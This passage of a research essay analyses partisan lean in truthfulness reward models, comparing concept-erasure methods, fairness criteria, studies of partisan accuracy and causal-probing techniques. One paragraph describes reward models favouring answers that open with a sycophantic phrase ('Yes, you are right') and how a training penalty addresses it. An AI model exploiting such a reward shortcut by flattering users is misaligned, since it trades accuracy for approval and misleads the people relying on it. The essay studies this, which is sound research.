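m1 + p1·d = m0 + p0·d, and therefore m1 − m0 = −(p1 − p0)·d.

If left-leaning claims are true more often than right-leaning ones, every left-leaning claim has to score lower than a right-leaning claim with the same truth value. The table shows the calculation for d = 1 with invented shares, first with 60% of left-leaning and 40% of right-leaning claims true, then with those percentages swapped.

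| Claim | Reward for truth only | Equal averages, left 60% true, right 40% | Equal averages, left 40% true, right 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, left-leaning | 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| False, left-leaning | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| True, right-leaning | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| False, right-leaning | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the 60/40 case, a true left-leaning claim scores 0.2 below an equally true right-leaning one, so the Bradley–Terry formula now gives the right-leaning claim a 55% chance of being preferred. The probability that a true left-leaning claim beats a false right-leaning one falls from 73% to 69%, while the probability that a true right-leaning claim beats a false left-leaning one rises to 77%. If the shares were reversed, right-leaning claims would receive the same penalty.

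The derivation uses only averages, so it holds whether the developer closes the gap by projection, retraining or a loss penalty. The developer could avoid the offset by rewarding truth less on one side. In the 60/40 case, truth would have to add 0.67 for left-leaning claims and 1 for right-leaning ones, so true left-leaning claims would still score lower than true right-leaning ones.

The offset also stays in the model when the claims change. Suppose the developer equalises the averages on the 60/40 set and then scores a new set in which half of each side's claims are true. Because of the correction, the left now averages 0.3 and the right 0.5, whereas a reward for truth alone would give both sides the same average.

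### Two kinds of erasure that conflict

He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result for concept erasure in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. They study a privacy problem in which a hospital wants to share the vectors that an image encoder computes from X-rays, so that others can detect one condition without learning something else about the patients. The theorem covers any yes-or-no task and any yes-or-no attribute, so truth can be the task and political side the attribute. Applying it to truthfulness reward models is an inference, but the algebra is the same for a linear reward head.

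Two kinds of erasure are at issue:

- **Global erasure** gives left- and right-leaning claims the same mean hidden state across the whole set. LEACE does this.
- **Truth-conditional erasure** gives them the same mean among true claims, and separately the same mean among false claims.

He and colleagues show that if truth and side are correlated, no set of hidden states can satisfy both truth-conditional and global erasure and still carry a linear truth signal. Under truth-conditional erasure, a linear reward has the same average on both sides, g1 for true claims and g0 for false ones. If p1 is the share of the left's claims that are true and p0 is the share of the right's, the left averages g0 + p1·(g1 − g0) and the right averages g0 + p0·(g1 − g0). These averages differ by (p1 − p0)·(g1 − g0), and global erasure requires this difference to be zero. Because truth and side are correlated,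 p1 and p0 differ, so g1 must equal g0 and the reward no longer separates true claims from false ones.

Global erasure alone doesn't have to destroy the truth signal, because the reward can keep it by treating the sides unequally within each truth label, as in the table. SPLINCE holds the truth signal fixed while it erases ideology, so it guarantees some unequal treatment of this kind whenever truth and side are correlated.

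The geometry shows how this happens to a reward head that was unbiased to begin with. Let t be the difference between the mean true and the mean false hidden state on each side, and g the difference between left and right among equally true claims. The overall left–right difference, which LEACE removes, is then

m_L − m_R = g + (p1 − p0)·t.

Part of what LEACE removes as ideology is truth signal. Suppose the truth direction is t = (1, 0), the ideology direction is g = (0, 1), and the head w = (1, 0) ignores ideology. If 60% of left-leaning content and 40% of right-leaning content is true, the difference to remove is (0.2, 1). When the two coordinates are uncorrelated with variance one, the edited head is about (0.96, −0.19). It now has a negative weight on left-leaning content, one-fifth the size of its weight on truth. Truth-conditional erasure removes only g and leaves this head unchanged.

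Even when both sides are right equally often, a reward model can have no overall partisan gap and still be biased among claims of the same truth value. It might favour the left among true claims and the right among false ones, and the two leans would cancel in the average. A developer who checks only the overall gap would miss both.

### How truth-conditional erasure works

He and colleagues' method, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), changes the target of LEACE and keeps the rest. For a truthfulness reward model, it would work as follows:

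1. Label each claim in a fitting set for both truth and political side.
2. Compute the difference between left and right among the true claims, and again among the false claims.
3. Apply LEACE as before, but remove everything that lies in the plane of those two differences.

The LEACE formula changes only in P, which now projects onto up to two directions instead of one. The developer needs the labels only to fit the map, and can then apply it to every new claim without knowing whether that claim is true.

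On the fitting data, every linear reward then has the same average for left and right within each truth label. The remaining partisan gap is exactly (p1 − p0) times the truth gap, or 0.2 in the 60/40 example. On a new set with equal shares, the gap would be zero if the left and right averages within each truth label stayed equal.

TC-LEACE doesn't solve the problem of overlapping directions. If the left–right difference among equally true claims points partly along the truth direction, removing that difference still weakens the truth signal, and removing two directions may weaken the signal more than removing one.

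### Tests on faces and chest X-rays

He and colleagues tested the method on image encoders, not on text or reward models. One test used CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs labeled for attributes such as smiling or high cheekbones. In each of 85 pairs of attributes, one was the task and the other was the property to erase. The strength of the association between them, which corresponds to p1 − p0, ranged from 0 to 0.68. The researchers measured how well a linear probe could still perform the task on four general-purpose encoders.

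LEACE did most of its damage on comparisons between the two groups, such as a smiling face with high cheekbones against an unsmiling face without them. On these, LEACE lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.011 to 0.014 on average, and TC-LEACE lowered it by 0.004 to 0.007. The benefit came almost entirely from strongly associated pairs. In the top third, where the average association was 0.23, TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of the drop. In the bottom third it did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes an extra direction. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement did not reach the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

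The other main test used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the property to erase was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for one. The association was very strong. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, against 11% of those without. With RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays, the results for a linear probe were:

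| | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a collapsed lung, all comparisons | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung with a tube, against neither | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Collapsed lung without a tube, against neither | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |

*AUROC. The middle row combines two figures that He and colleagues report.*

After LEACE, the probe was much worse at detecting collapsed lungs in patients who had a tube. These patients correspond to the true claims of the side that is right more often, which the derivation predicts will be disadvantaged. Part of the original 0.95 came from a shortcut, since classifiers of this kind are known to rely on a visible tube. But TC-LEACE also outperformed LEACE on images with no tube, so it wasn't merely preserving the shortcut.

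A small neural network, used as a more flexible probe, lost only 0.021 under LEACE because it could recover much of the diagnosis nonlinearly. A reward head is linear, like the probes that lost the most.

The researchers also derive a formula that predicts the loss before anything is erased, assuming that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in every group. Its predictions explained 92 to 96% of the variation between pairs on the face attributes, but somewhat overestimated the loss on the X-rays. In the 60/40 example, if a reward model ranks a true claim above a false one 90% of the time before erasure, the formula predicts about 85% afterward when the true claim is left-leaning and the false one right-leaning, and 94% in the opposite case. If the set has as many left- as right-leaning claims, overall accuracy falls only to about 89%. A benchmark that reports only overall accuracy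 would barely show the change, even though the model now treats the two sides' true claims quite differently.

An audit can also make a method look worse than it is. From the erased X-ray vectors alone, the chest tube was easier to predict after TC-LEACE than after LEACE (AUROC 0.857 against 0.804). Within each diagnosis, it was about equally hard to predict after either method (0.767 and 0.771). The overall difference arose because TC-LEACE preserves the information about the tube that the diagnosis itself provides. Similarly, an audit that checks only the average partisan gap of a truthfulness reward model could fail a model whose gap comes entirely from accuracy.

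### Independence and separation

Researchers on algorithmic fairness have argued about the same choice for decades, most famously over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, define the three standard conditions, which translate to rewards as follows:

- **Independence:** rewards have the same distribution for left- and right-leaning claims.
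- **Separation:** rewards have the same distribution for both sides among true claims, and again among false claims.
- **Sufficiency:** among claims with a given reward, the same share is true on both sides.

Global and truth-conditional erasure are weaker versions of independence and separation, since they equalise only averages. Matsui Smola and Smola show that when the two groups have different base rates (here, different shares of true claims), a score that satisfies both independence and separation contains no information about the outcome. This follows from the argument above, applied to whole distributions. Veitch and colleagues had also noted that the two conditions generally conflict.

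*Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) interprets a demand for independence as either an assumption that group and outcome are unrelated or a wish for a special intervention in favour of one group. For factual claims, a developer who insists on equal average rewards for both sides is either assuming that they are right equally often or deliberately helping the side that is right less often. Either could be defensible, but the developer should know which they are doing.

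The same paper criticizes separation more strongly, describing it as counterproductive in most settings. The objection has some merit here. Suppose a reward model can't tell which claims in a certain group are true, but has learned that 60% of the left-leaning claims and 40% of the right-leaning ones are. Its best estimate of the probability of truth is then 0.6 for every left-leaning claim and 0.4 for every right-leaning one. True left-leaning claims therefore score 0.2 higher than true right-leaning ones, which violates separation. Making the scores equal would discard information that improves the estimates.

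This problem is general, since Matsui Smola and Smola show that when base rates are unequal, only a perfect score can satisfy both separation and sufficiency. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) shows that a score close to the best achievable accuracy will generally violate separation, and that the violation grows as the base rates move apart. Ordinary truthfulness training on political claims would therefore tend to make a reward model favor one side even among equally true claims, and truth-conditional erasure would reduce accuracy wherever the model is unsure.

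That tradeoff seems worthwhile in a reward model. A forecaster who guesses from party membership affects only the forecast, but a language model trained against a reward model that guesses this way learns to prefer one side's claims whenever the facts are unclear. This view sets out to protect the accurate part of the correlation, which comes from the model recognising true claims as true. Guessing whether a claim is true from the side it belongs to is closer to what most people mean by bias.

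*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies both conditions to reward models. It adds a penalty during training that pushes rewards to be independent of an unwanted feature, either across all answers together or separately within the chosen and the rejected answers. In the paper's sycophancy data, the phrase "Yes, you are right" opens the chosen answer 80% of the time and the rejected answer the other 20%. So 80% of the answers with the phrase are better answers, compared with 20% of those without it, a difference of 60 percentage points. By the derivation above, fully enforcing the penalty across all answers together would make a good answer score lower with the phrase than without it, by 60% of the reward for being good. Enforcing it separately within chosen and rejected answers would not have this effect.

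### What neutrality asks of opinions and of facts

Pure opinions are neither true nor false, so giving both sides the same average reward on them doesn't reduce accuracy. This view therefore can't justify the lean that Fulay and colleagues measured on TwinViews, which consists mostly of policy opinions. At most, a difference in accuracy between the sides could explain how that lean arose, if the model learned to associate one side with truth from factual claims and carried the association over to opinions.

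Equal rewards are still not neutral in every sense. Fisher and colleagues argue that complete neutrality is impossible, partly because a moderate position between left and right is itself a political position. They also distinguish neutrality of intent from neutrality of consequences. A developer might intend to be fair and still train a reward model that gives one side's true claims lower scores. Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, they treat neutrality as a matter of degree, which suits the partisan gap better than a pass-or-fail test because the gap can be larger or smaller.

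For factual claims, they warn of "both-sidesism", in which a system presents less credible views as equally valid. A reward model that gives each side's factual claims the same average score could produce something similar, even if nobody decided that the claims were equally credible. Truth-conditional neutrality avoids this because it requires equal treatment only between claims that are equally true.

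Official rules call for both accuracy and neutrality. In December 2025, the White House budget director issued guidance on applying that July's US executive order. The memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), suggests that agencies could ask vendors for the results of bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics. The order's neutrality principle forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This standard mainly concerns intent, and the memo doesn't address whether a gap that results from accuracy would count against a model.

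Newer contract terms put more weight on accuracy. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, has dropped the ban on embedding partisan judgments from its standard AI clause. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The government may still test for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content". If it measures bias by average differences between the sides on factual questions, a model's accuracy could improve its truthfulness score while worsening its bias score.

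### Who decides which disputed claims are true

The main difficulty for this view is that truth-conditional erasure needs truth labels for political claims, and people disagree about many of those labels. Global erasure needs only labels for which side a claim belongs to, and the two parties can usually agree on those.

Biased truth labels would bias the reward. Suppose half of each side's claims are true, but the labellers mark 60% of the left's as true and 40% of the right's. A reward model that learned these labels would score the left's claims higher by an average of 0.2 for each unit of reward that a "true" label adds. Truth-conditional erasure would not remove this gap, because the labels account for all of it. The labellers' political bias would then look like a genuine correlation backed by a mathematical guarantee.

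Truth-conditional erasure does less harm than global erasure only when the labels' error in measuring the difference in accuracy between the two sides is smaller than the difference itself. Global erasure is off by the real difference times d. Truth-conditional erasure is off by the labels' error times d, ignoring the smaller effect of wrong labels on d. If the left is really ahead by 5 percentage points and the labels show 20, global erasure is off by 0.05·d and truth-conditional erasure by 0.15·d. If the real difference is 20 points and the labels show 25, the errors are 0.20·d and 0.05·d. When the two sides are nearly equal in accuracy, even slightly biased labels make global erasure safer.

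The shares also depend on who chose the claims. A fact-checking site that mostly picks doubtful statements from one party will produce a difference even if every verdict is correct. This selection does less damage to truth-conditional erasure than wrong verdicts do, because the method equalises the sides within each truth label and doesn't fix the size of the gap in advance. Fulay and colleagues add that a factual matter can become politicised over time, as climate change did, so claims that nobody disputes today may be disputed later.

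One response is to fit the eraser only on claims whose truth both sides accept, including some awkward for each side. But it is not safe to assume that the result carries over to disputed claims, because truth probes trained on simple facts do much worse on complicated ones. The fitting set must also contain enough true and false claims from each side. In the X-ray study, only about a hundred images per fitting set showed a tube but no collapsed lung, and there TC-LEACE hid the tube from a linear probe slightly less well than LEACE did. The vectors in that study had 768 dimensions, while the hidden states of a large reward model have several thousand, so estimates from a rare category, such as false claims from a side that is nearly always right in the set, would be even less reliable.

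Another response avoids truth labels for political claims. A developer could estimate the left–right difference from pure opinions, where unequal accuracy can't contribute to it, and remove that direction from the reward for factual claims too. In the notation above, this would estimate g without the extra term (p1 − p0)·t. It works only if partisanship varies along the same direction in opinions and factual claims, and if the opinion pairs are free of the imbalance in negation that affects TwinViews. Checking the result would still require factual claims from both sides with labels that both sides trust, but a few hundred might be enough, far fewer than fitting an eraser would require.

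## Where the correlation between truth and ideology comes from

A correlation between truth and political side may be an accident of the data, or one side's claims may really be true more often. A developer can remove an accidental correlation without losing anything that helps tell true claims from false ones. But if one side is right more often, forcing both sides to the same average score penalises accurate claims. The four views differ first on where the correlation comes from.

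The lean in Fulay and colleagues' truthfulness reward models has three plausible sources, and each predicts something different.

| Source | The lean should vary with | The lean should survive |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | the base model | a change of truthfulness dataset |
| Training data and raters | the dataset and the people who wrote or rated it | a change of base model |
| Real differences in accuracy | the share of each side's claims that are true, topic by topic | a change of either, if the new text and labels are accurate |

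These sources can overlap. A real difference in accuracy can reach a reward model only through text or labels, so tracing the model's political lean to pretraining doesn't show that the lean is spurious. The pretraining text might link left-leaning language with truth because of who writes textbooks, or because the left-leaning claims in it were more often accurate.

### What reward models inherit from their base models

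The best evidence for inheritance comes from Christian and colleagues, who studied ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. They had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared the ranks of words that psychologists had sorted into "agency" (individual achievement, as in "success") and "communion" (relationships, as in "love"). Across 27 positively worded versions of the question, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Across 27 negatively worded versions, such as those asking for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations.

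Finished reward models differ in more than their base model, so the researchers also trained their own from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In runs of different sizes, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate the gap, and a similar gap between Qwen and the other two families still remained. The same split was present in the pretrained models' word probabilities before any preference training.

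Christian and colleagues present pretraining as the source of reward model bias, and mention the political lean found by Fulay and colleagues as a case not yet explained. Pretraining is therefore still a hypothesis for party politics. On moral vocabulary, the Llama-based models favoured words about authority and fairness, and the Gemma-based ones favoured care, loyalty and sanctity. Psychologists usually associate care and fairness with liberals and the other three with conservatives, so neither family's preferences match the left or the right. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the family that favoured the words also ranked them higher as answers to "the worst thing ever", which looks more like a habit of vocabulary than a value.

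Inheritance alone also can't produce the lean in a truthfulness reward model. A new reward head normally starts with random weights, so the direction of the lean has to come from training on true and false statements. If left and right leans were equally likely and the 12 cases were independent, 11 or more left leans would occur about 0.3% of the time. The cases aren't independent, so the real probability is higher, but the consistency still suggests that training on each of four quite different datasets led the head to use something that Pythia already associated with left-leaning text. The training data could do little to correct this association, because the group had removed the political content that its search found.

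### The politics of the pretraining text

Pythia was trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 175,000 of its documents and used two language models to classify each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. 4.46% were left-leaning and 1.75% were right-leaning, a ratio of 2.55 to 1. The ratios for three other pretraining collections ranged from 1.66 to 2.27. The classifier's errors probably make these ratios too low, since it identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones in a set of news articles labelled by people.

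But a surplus of left-leaning text does not by itself create a correlation between truth and the left. If half of the claims on each side were true, a claim's political side would not predict whether it was true, regardless of the surplus. A surplus could still matter by making left-leaning wording more familiar to the model. If a reward head learns to treat familiarity as part of truth, it would score left-leaning statements higher. Ceron and colleagues did not test this.

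Ceron and colleagues compared the stances in each model's training text with the model's own stances on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. The average correlation was 0.88, though they state that this is not causal evidence. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia and the Pile, the correlation was 0.66, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.93, partly because Pythia gave so many invalid answers. Even the 0.88 is hard to interpret, because the four pretraining collections have such similar stances (an average correlation of 0.96) that a model would probably match another model's training text about as well as its own.

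Pythia's answers slightly favoured restrictive migration policy, whereas the truthfulness reward models built on smaller Pythia models scored left-leaning statements on immigration higher than right-leaning ones. So the reward models' lean doesn't look like a copy of the base model's answers.

The subjects of the documents match the models' leanings somewhat better. Across the collections, left-leaning documents concentrated on LGBTQ rights and renewable energy, among other things, and right-leaning ones on taxation, gun laws and law enforcement. The truthfulness reward models lean left on LGBTQ rights and renewable energy, and right on taxation and the death penalty. The exception is gun control, on which they lean slightly left. This comparison was made after the fact and covers only a handful of topics, but the overall pattern is what one would expect if the models had learned which side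 usually writes about a subject.

### Raters and the choice of training data

Ordinary reward models learn from people's preferences, so left-leaning raters could produce left-leaning scores. *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang's comparison of seven such models with American survey respondents, gives this explanation little support. The models matched less-educated Southerners best and people with more extreme political ideologies relatively poorly. Although the models had different training data, their rankings of all 60 demographic groups by how well they matched had an average correlation of 0.67. If each model had copied its own raters, the rankings would probably have agreed less, unless the raters were much alike.

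However, the study can't rule out this explanation. Yang compared the models with survey respondents, not with the raters whose choices trained them. The nearly equal scores for every option, noted earlier, could also produce the same rankings in all seven models without any influence from raters.

The data developers choose after pretraining may matter more. Ceron and colleagues examined two post-training sets for the open model OLMo 3. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.28 to 1 in the example conversations and by 4.46 to 1 in the preference data. Political documents were rarer in these sets than in pretraining text, but more lopsided. These counts don't show whether the left-leaning answers in the preference data were the preferred ones.

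None of this applies directly to the truthfulness reward models, because Pythia had received no preference training. The people or language models that wrote the true and false answers in their training data could pass on a political lean only through wording. When Fulay and colleagues controlled for style, they found signs of this in one of the four datasets, the one GPT-4 and Gemini had written.

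Raters would matter much more if a developer added political claims with truth labels. For *In Crowd Veritas*, Soprano (2023) collected thousands of truth judgments from non-experts and found that they often agreed with experts' judgments. But Soprano warns that raters' cognitive biases can end up in the datasets used to train fact-checking systems.

### Whether one side's claims are more often true

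Most of the evidence for a real difference in accuracy comes from American social media. *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes his team's study in *Nature*. They sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had shared an election hashtag in October 2020, half for Biden and half for Trump, and looked at which news sites these users linked to. Eight professional fact-checkers rated 60 sites for trustworthiness, as did politically balanced groups of laypeople. By either set of ratings, users of Trump hashtags shared four times as many links to low-quality sites as users of Biden hashtags. The team found similar associations in seven other datasets, which included data from 16 countries.

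The balanced panels are good evidence against the claim that left-leaning fact-checkers create the difference. But a site's quality is only a rough guide to whether an article is true. David Rand, one of the researchers, also cautions that these users don't represent Americans in general and that the study covers a particular period.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined individual posts instead. They used Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users write notes on posts they consider misleading. The system rates a note as helpful only when users who normally disagree with each other approve of it. Between January 2023 and June 2024, Republicans had 2.3 times as many posts flagged by helpful notes as Democrats did.

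That ratio has two parts. Users proposed 1.5 times as many notes on Republicans' posts as on Democrats', and the notes on Republicans' posts were about 1.5 times as likely to be rated helpful (10.4% against 6.8%). The first part could reflect who volunteers to write notes. The second is harder to explain that way, because notes that Democrats wrote out of partisanship should be rated helpful less often, not more. Republicans' posting volume doesn't explain the ratio either, because Democrats wrote the larger share of a random sample of 474,394 posts.

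Still, counting flagged posts doesn't measure what fraction of each side's claims is true, which the previous section called p1 and p0. A study by Kelly Garrett and Robert Bond, described in Ohio State University's *Conservatives more susceptible to believing falsehoods* (2021), comes closer. They picked ten true and ten false viral political stories every two weeks from January to June 2019. A separate group of people judged that 65% of the true claims would help liberals and 10% would help conservatives. For the false claims, the figures were 23% and 46%.

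These percentages imply that about 74% of the claims helping liberals were true, compared with 18% of those helping conservatives. The size of this gap depends on the researchers' decision to make half of the stories true. If 90% of viral stories were true and the other percentages stayed the same, the shares would be 96% and 66%. The period also matters because, with a Republican president in office, accurate reports of government failures would tend to help liberals. One of the true claims, for example, concerned overcrowding in migrant facilities in Texas. The balance might be different under a Democratic president.

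### How the selection of claims affects the result

*Truth and Bias, Left and Right* (Clemm von Hohenberg, 2023) shows that partisan differences in telling true news from false can depend on which claims a researcher picks. An earlier experiment with 24 headlines had found that Clinton supporters were better at this than Trump supporters. Clemm von Hohenberg repeatedly drew 16 of the 24 headlines at random and recalculated the result. Clinton supporters did significantly better in only 49.2% of the draws.

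In his own experiment, 1,393 Americans each rated the accuracy of some of 80 news items, drawn at random from Google News and three fact-checking sites, on a scale from 0 to 6. The most liberal participants rated true items 1.13 points above false ones on average, and the most conservative rated them 0.6 points above. But liberals were swayed more by whether an item suited their politics. Both differences tended to disappear when he balanced the items so that the true ones suited each side equally often, and so did the false ones.

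All 31 false items in this experiment came from the fact-checkers' archives, and more of them favored conservative views than liberal ones. Clemm von Hohenberg calls the fact-checkers' selection "somewhat of a black box", so the false items may lean more conservative than misinformation in general does.

Despite these problems, most of the evidence shows a gap in the same direction. *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 31 studies, found that Democrats were better than Republicans at distinguishing true news from false. But *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* reports experiments in which motivating people to be accurate closed a substantial part of the gap.

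The average difference between the sides also may not hold on a particular subject. Republicans wrote most of the flagged posts in all five of Renault and colleagues' topic groups, from 64% on the economy to 82% on health, but such broad groups could include narrower subjects on which the left does worse. For example, some environmental campaigners on the left have long denied that approved genetically modified foods are as safe to eat as conventional ones, despite the conclusions of major scientific reviews. A reward model that relied on the average difference would get such cases wrong, and research on accuracy is poorly suited to finding them because it has mostly compared the sides across mixed sets of news.

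### Equal bias and unequal accuracy

*At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) combined 51 experiments on whether people judge information more favourably when it supports their politics. The experiments had more than 18,000 participants, according to UCI School of Social Ecology's *Bias is bipartisan, new meta-analysis finds*. The effect was nearly the same for liberals (r = 0.235) and conservatives (r = 0.255), which seems at first to contradict the findings above.

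Equally biased people can differ in accuracy, because accuracy also depends on the claims they encounter. Suppose a liberal and a conservative each believe every claim that helps their side and reject every claim that helps the other. On the partisan claims in Garrett and Bond's study, the liberal would be right about 77% of the time and the conservative about 23%. Garrett attributes most of the conservatives' disadvantage to the supply of misinformation, though they remained slightly more likely to hold misperceptions after he and Bond accounted for this.

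Researchers disagree about whether the bias is equal. Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, argue that this conclusion does not follow from the studies. According to the reply, *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (2019), they hold that the experiments were skewed towards finding symmetry and measured rational updating instead of bias. It is rational for someone with good grounds for a belief to be more sceptical of evidence against it. The reply defends the experiments as a fair comparison across a wide variety of core political issues. If Ditto et al. are right, a developer can't avoid biased truth labels by picking raters from the supposedly less biased side, and would do better to require agreement between raters from both sides.

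### Why accurate sharing doesn't make opinions true

Even if one side shares more falsehoods, its policy opinions are not necessarily mistaken. One false claim in Garrett and Bond's study was that Hillary Clinton had sold American uranium to Russia in exchange for donations. Among Republicans, 41% called it definitely true, compared with 2% of Democrats. That error has no bearing on whether taxes should be lower or whether employers should have to provide family leave. Those questions depend largely on how much weight to give different people's interests.

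The people who share a claim are also a poor sample of those who hold the related opinion. A few very active accounts can spread most of the falsehoods on one side, while millions of other people hold the same view for better reasons. The amount of misinformation on each side can change with the party in power or with what is profitable to publish, even when a policy's merits do not. Rand makes a similar point about enforcement, saying that the team's argument would be the same if liberals had shared more misinformation.

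Accuracy matters more when a position on a policy rests on a factual claim, such as that a basic income discourages work. Even then, the relevant evidence is about basic income, not about how reliable its opponents are in general.

### How much each source explains

No study has measured how much each of these sources contributes to the lean, and the existing evidence doesn't support percentage estimates. It does limit how much each source can explain in the truthfulness reward models. Preference raters contributed nothing directly, because Pythia was never trained on their ratings. The wording of the training data probably explains much of the lean in the three cases where models were trained on generated facts, and may explain some of it in the other nine.

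Pretraining is the most likely main source in those nine cases, because the three datasets behind them share little except the base models. This is largely an argument by elimination, since Christian and colleagues measured values other than party politics, and the correlation between training text and political stance was not statistically significant for Pythia.

Real differences in accuracy between left and right could explain part of the correlation that pretraining passed on, but how much is unknown. The social media studies cover people's posts and viral news, much of it from after 2020, when the Pile was compiled. No study has measured how often each side's claims in the Pile are true. The topics also don't match well, since health had the largest partisan difference on Community Notes, but the truthfulness reward models scored left- and right-leaning statements on healthcare almost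 equally. This mismatch is only weak evidence against the accuracy explanation, because health misinformation is often about vaccines, while the healthcare statements are probably mostly about insurance and public spending.

Real differences in accuracy can have had only an indirect effect on the gap for the policy opinions in TwinViews, but they could explain much more of a gap on factual political claims. The sources are even harder to separate for ordinary reward models, because the three that Fulay and colleagues tested differed in both preference data and base model.

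## Whether the reward really uses ideology, and how causal probing can tell

A link between truth and political side in the training text matters only if the reward depends on political side, and a probe can't show that it does. High probe accuracy means that the hidden states contain enough information to tell left from right, but the reward head may give that information no weight. The partisan gap would then have some other cause, such as tone or negation, and erasing ideology would be the wrong fix.

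Causal probing changes a property inside a model's hidden state and checks whether the output changes. Researchers developed the method mostly by studying grammar in the text encoder BERT, so the idea that it also works on truthfulness reward models is an inference.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, asked which grammatical properties BERT uses when it predicts a word. Their procedure has three steps:

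1. Erase the property with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), stopping when new probes do hardly better than guessing the commonest value.
2. Pass the altered hidden states to the rest of the model and measure how far its accuracy falls.
3. Remove the same number of random directions instead. If that does as much damage, there is no evidence that the model used the property.

The table gives four of their six properties, with accuracies in per cent.

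| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

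BERT's final layer evidently contains information about where phrases start, but the word predictions don't depend on it. Across all six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property damaged the predictions. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because removing any 738 of the 768 directions ruins the model.

Elazar and colleagues added a control to check whether the erasure removed too much. They gave the model back the true value of the erased property and retrained the output layer. For part of speech, accuracy recovered fully, so the erasure had removed little else that the model needed.

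The random-direction control is a much weaker test when an edit removes only one direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with the reward head's weights, so removing it hardly changes any score. Removing almost any direction along which real texts differ would change scores more. Better controls for a reward model would be directions fitted to shuffled party labels or to a non-political property such as formality.

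### Counterfactual edits

Instead of deleting a property, a researcher can replace it with its opposite. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, introduced a method for this called AlterRep. It starts from the same probes as INLP. For a single probe direction v of length one, let h_N be the part of the hidden state with no component along v. The two edited versions are

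h⁺ = h_N + α |v·h| v and h⁻ = h_N − α |v·h| v,

where α sets the strength. Whatever the text was, h⁺ lies on the positive side of the probe's boundary and h⁻ on the negative side. With several directions, AlterRep does this for each.

The test used sentences like "The skater the officers love is happy", where the verb has to agree with "skater" because the verb is outside the relative clause. Changing BERT's hidden state for the verb to the value for "inside the clause" should make agreement with "officers" more likely, and the probability of the wrong verb form, originally about 8%, did rise by up to 14 percentage points. Edits along random directions did not produce this pattern, and the real edits had no significant effect on sentences where the clause boundary makes no difference to the verb. Probes could detect the boundary at every layer, but in the 12-layer model the edits worked as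 predicted only in layers 5 to 8.

Ravfogel and colleagues warn that a negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, because later nonlinear layers may transform an edited state in unexpected ways. This is less of a worry at a linear reward head, which has no layers after it. The choice between deletion and reversal also hardly matters there. Deleting the component along v changes the reward by −(w·v)(v·h), and reversing it with α = 1 changes the reward by twice as much, so both changes are zero when w·v is zero.

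### Completeness and selectivity

An edit can fail by leaving some of the target property in place or by changing other properties. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measures both failures with validation probes trained on separate data in which the properties are independent of each other.

- **Completeness** is how closely the validation probe's output matches the intended result. After a reversal, the probe should be certain of the opposite value. After a deletion, it should give every value the same probability.
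- **Selectivity** is how little the outputs of validation probes for other properties change.
- **Reliability** is the harmonic mean of the two, 2CS / (C + S), which is low if either is low.

In a truthfulness reward model, the intervention would target political side while leaving truth unchanged. Canby and colleagues tested causal probing methods on singular and plural subjects in BERT. The table gives each method's final-layer scores at its most reliable setting.

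| Method | Kind of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear reversal | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear reversal | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Linear deletion | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| R-LACE | Linear deletion | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

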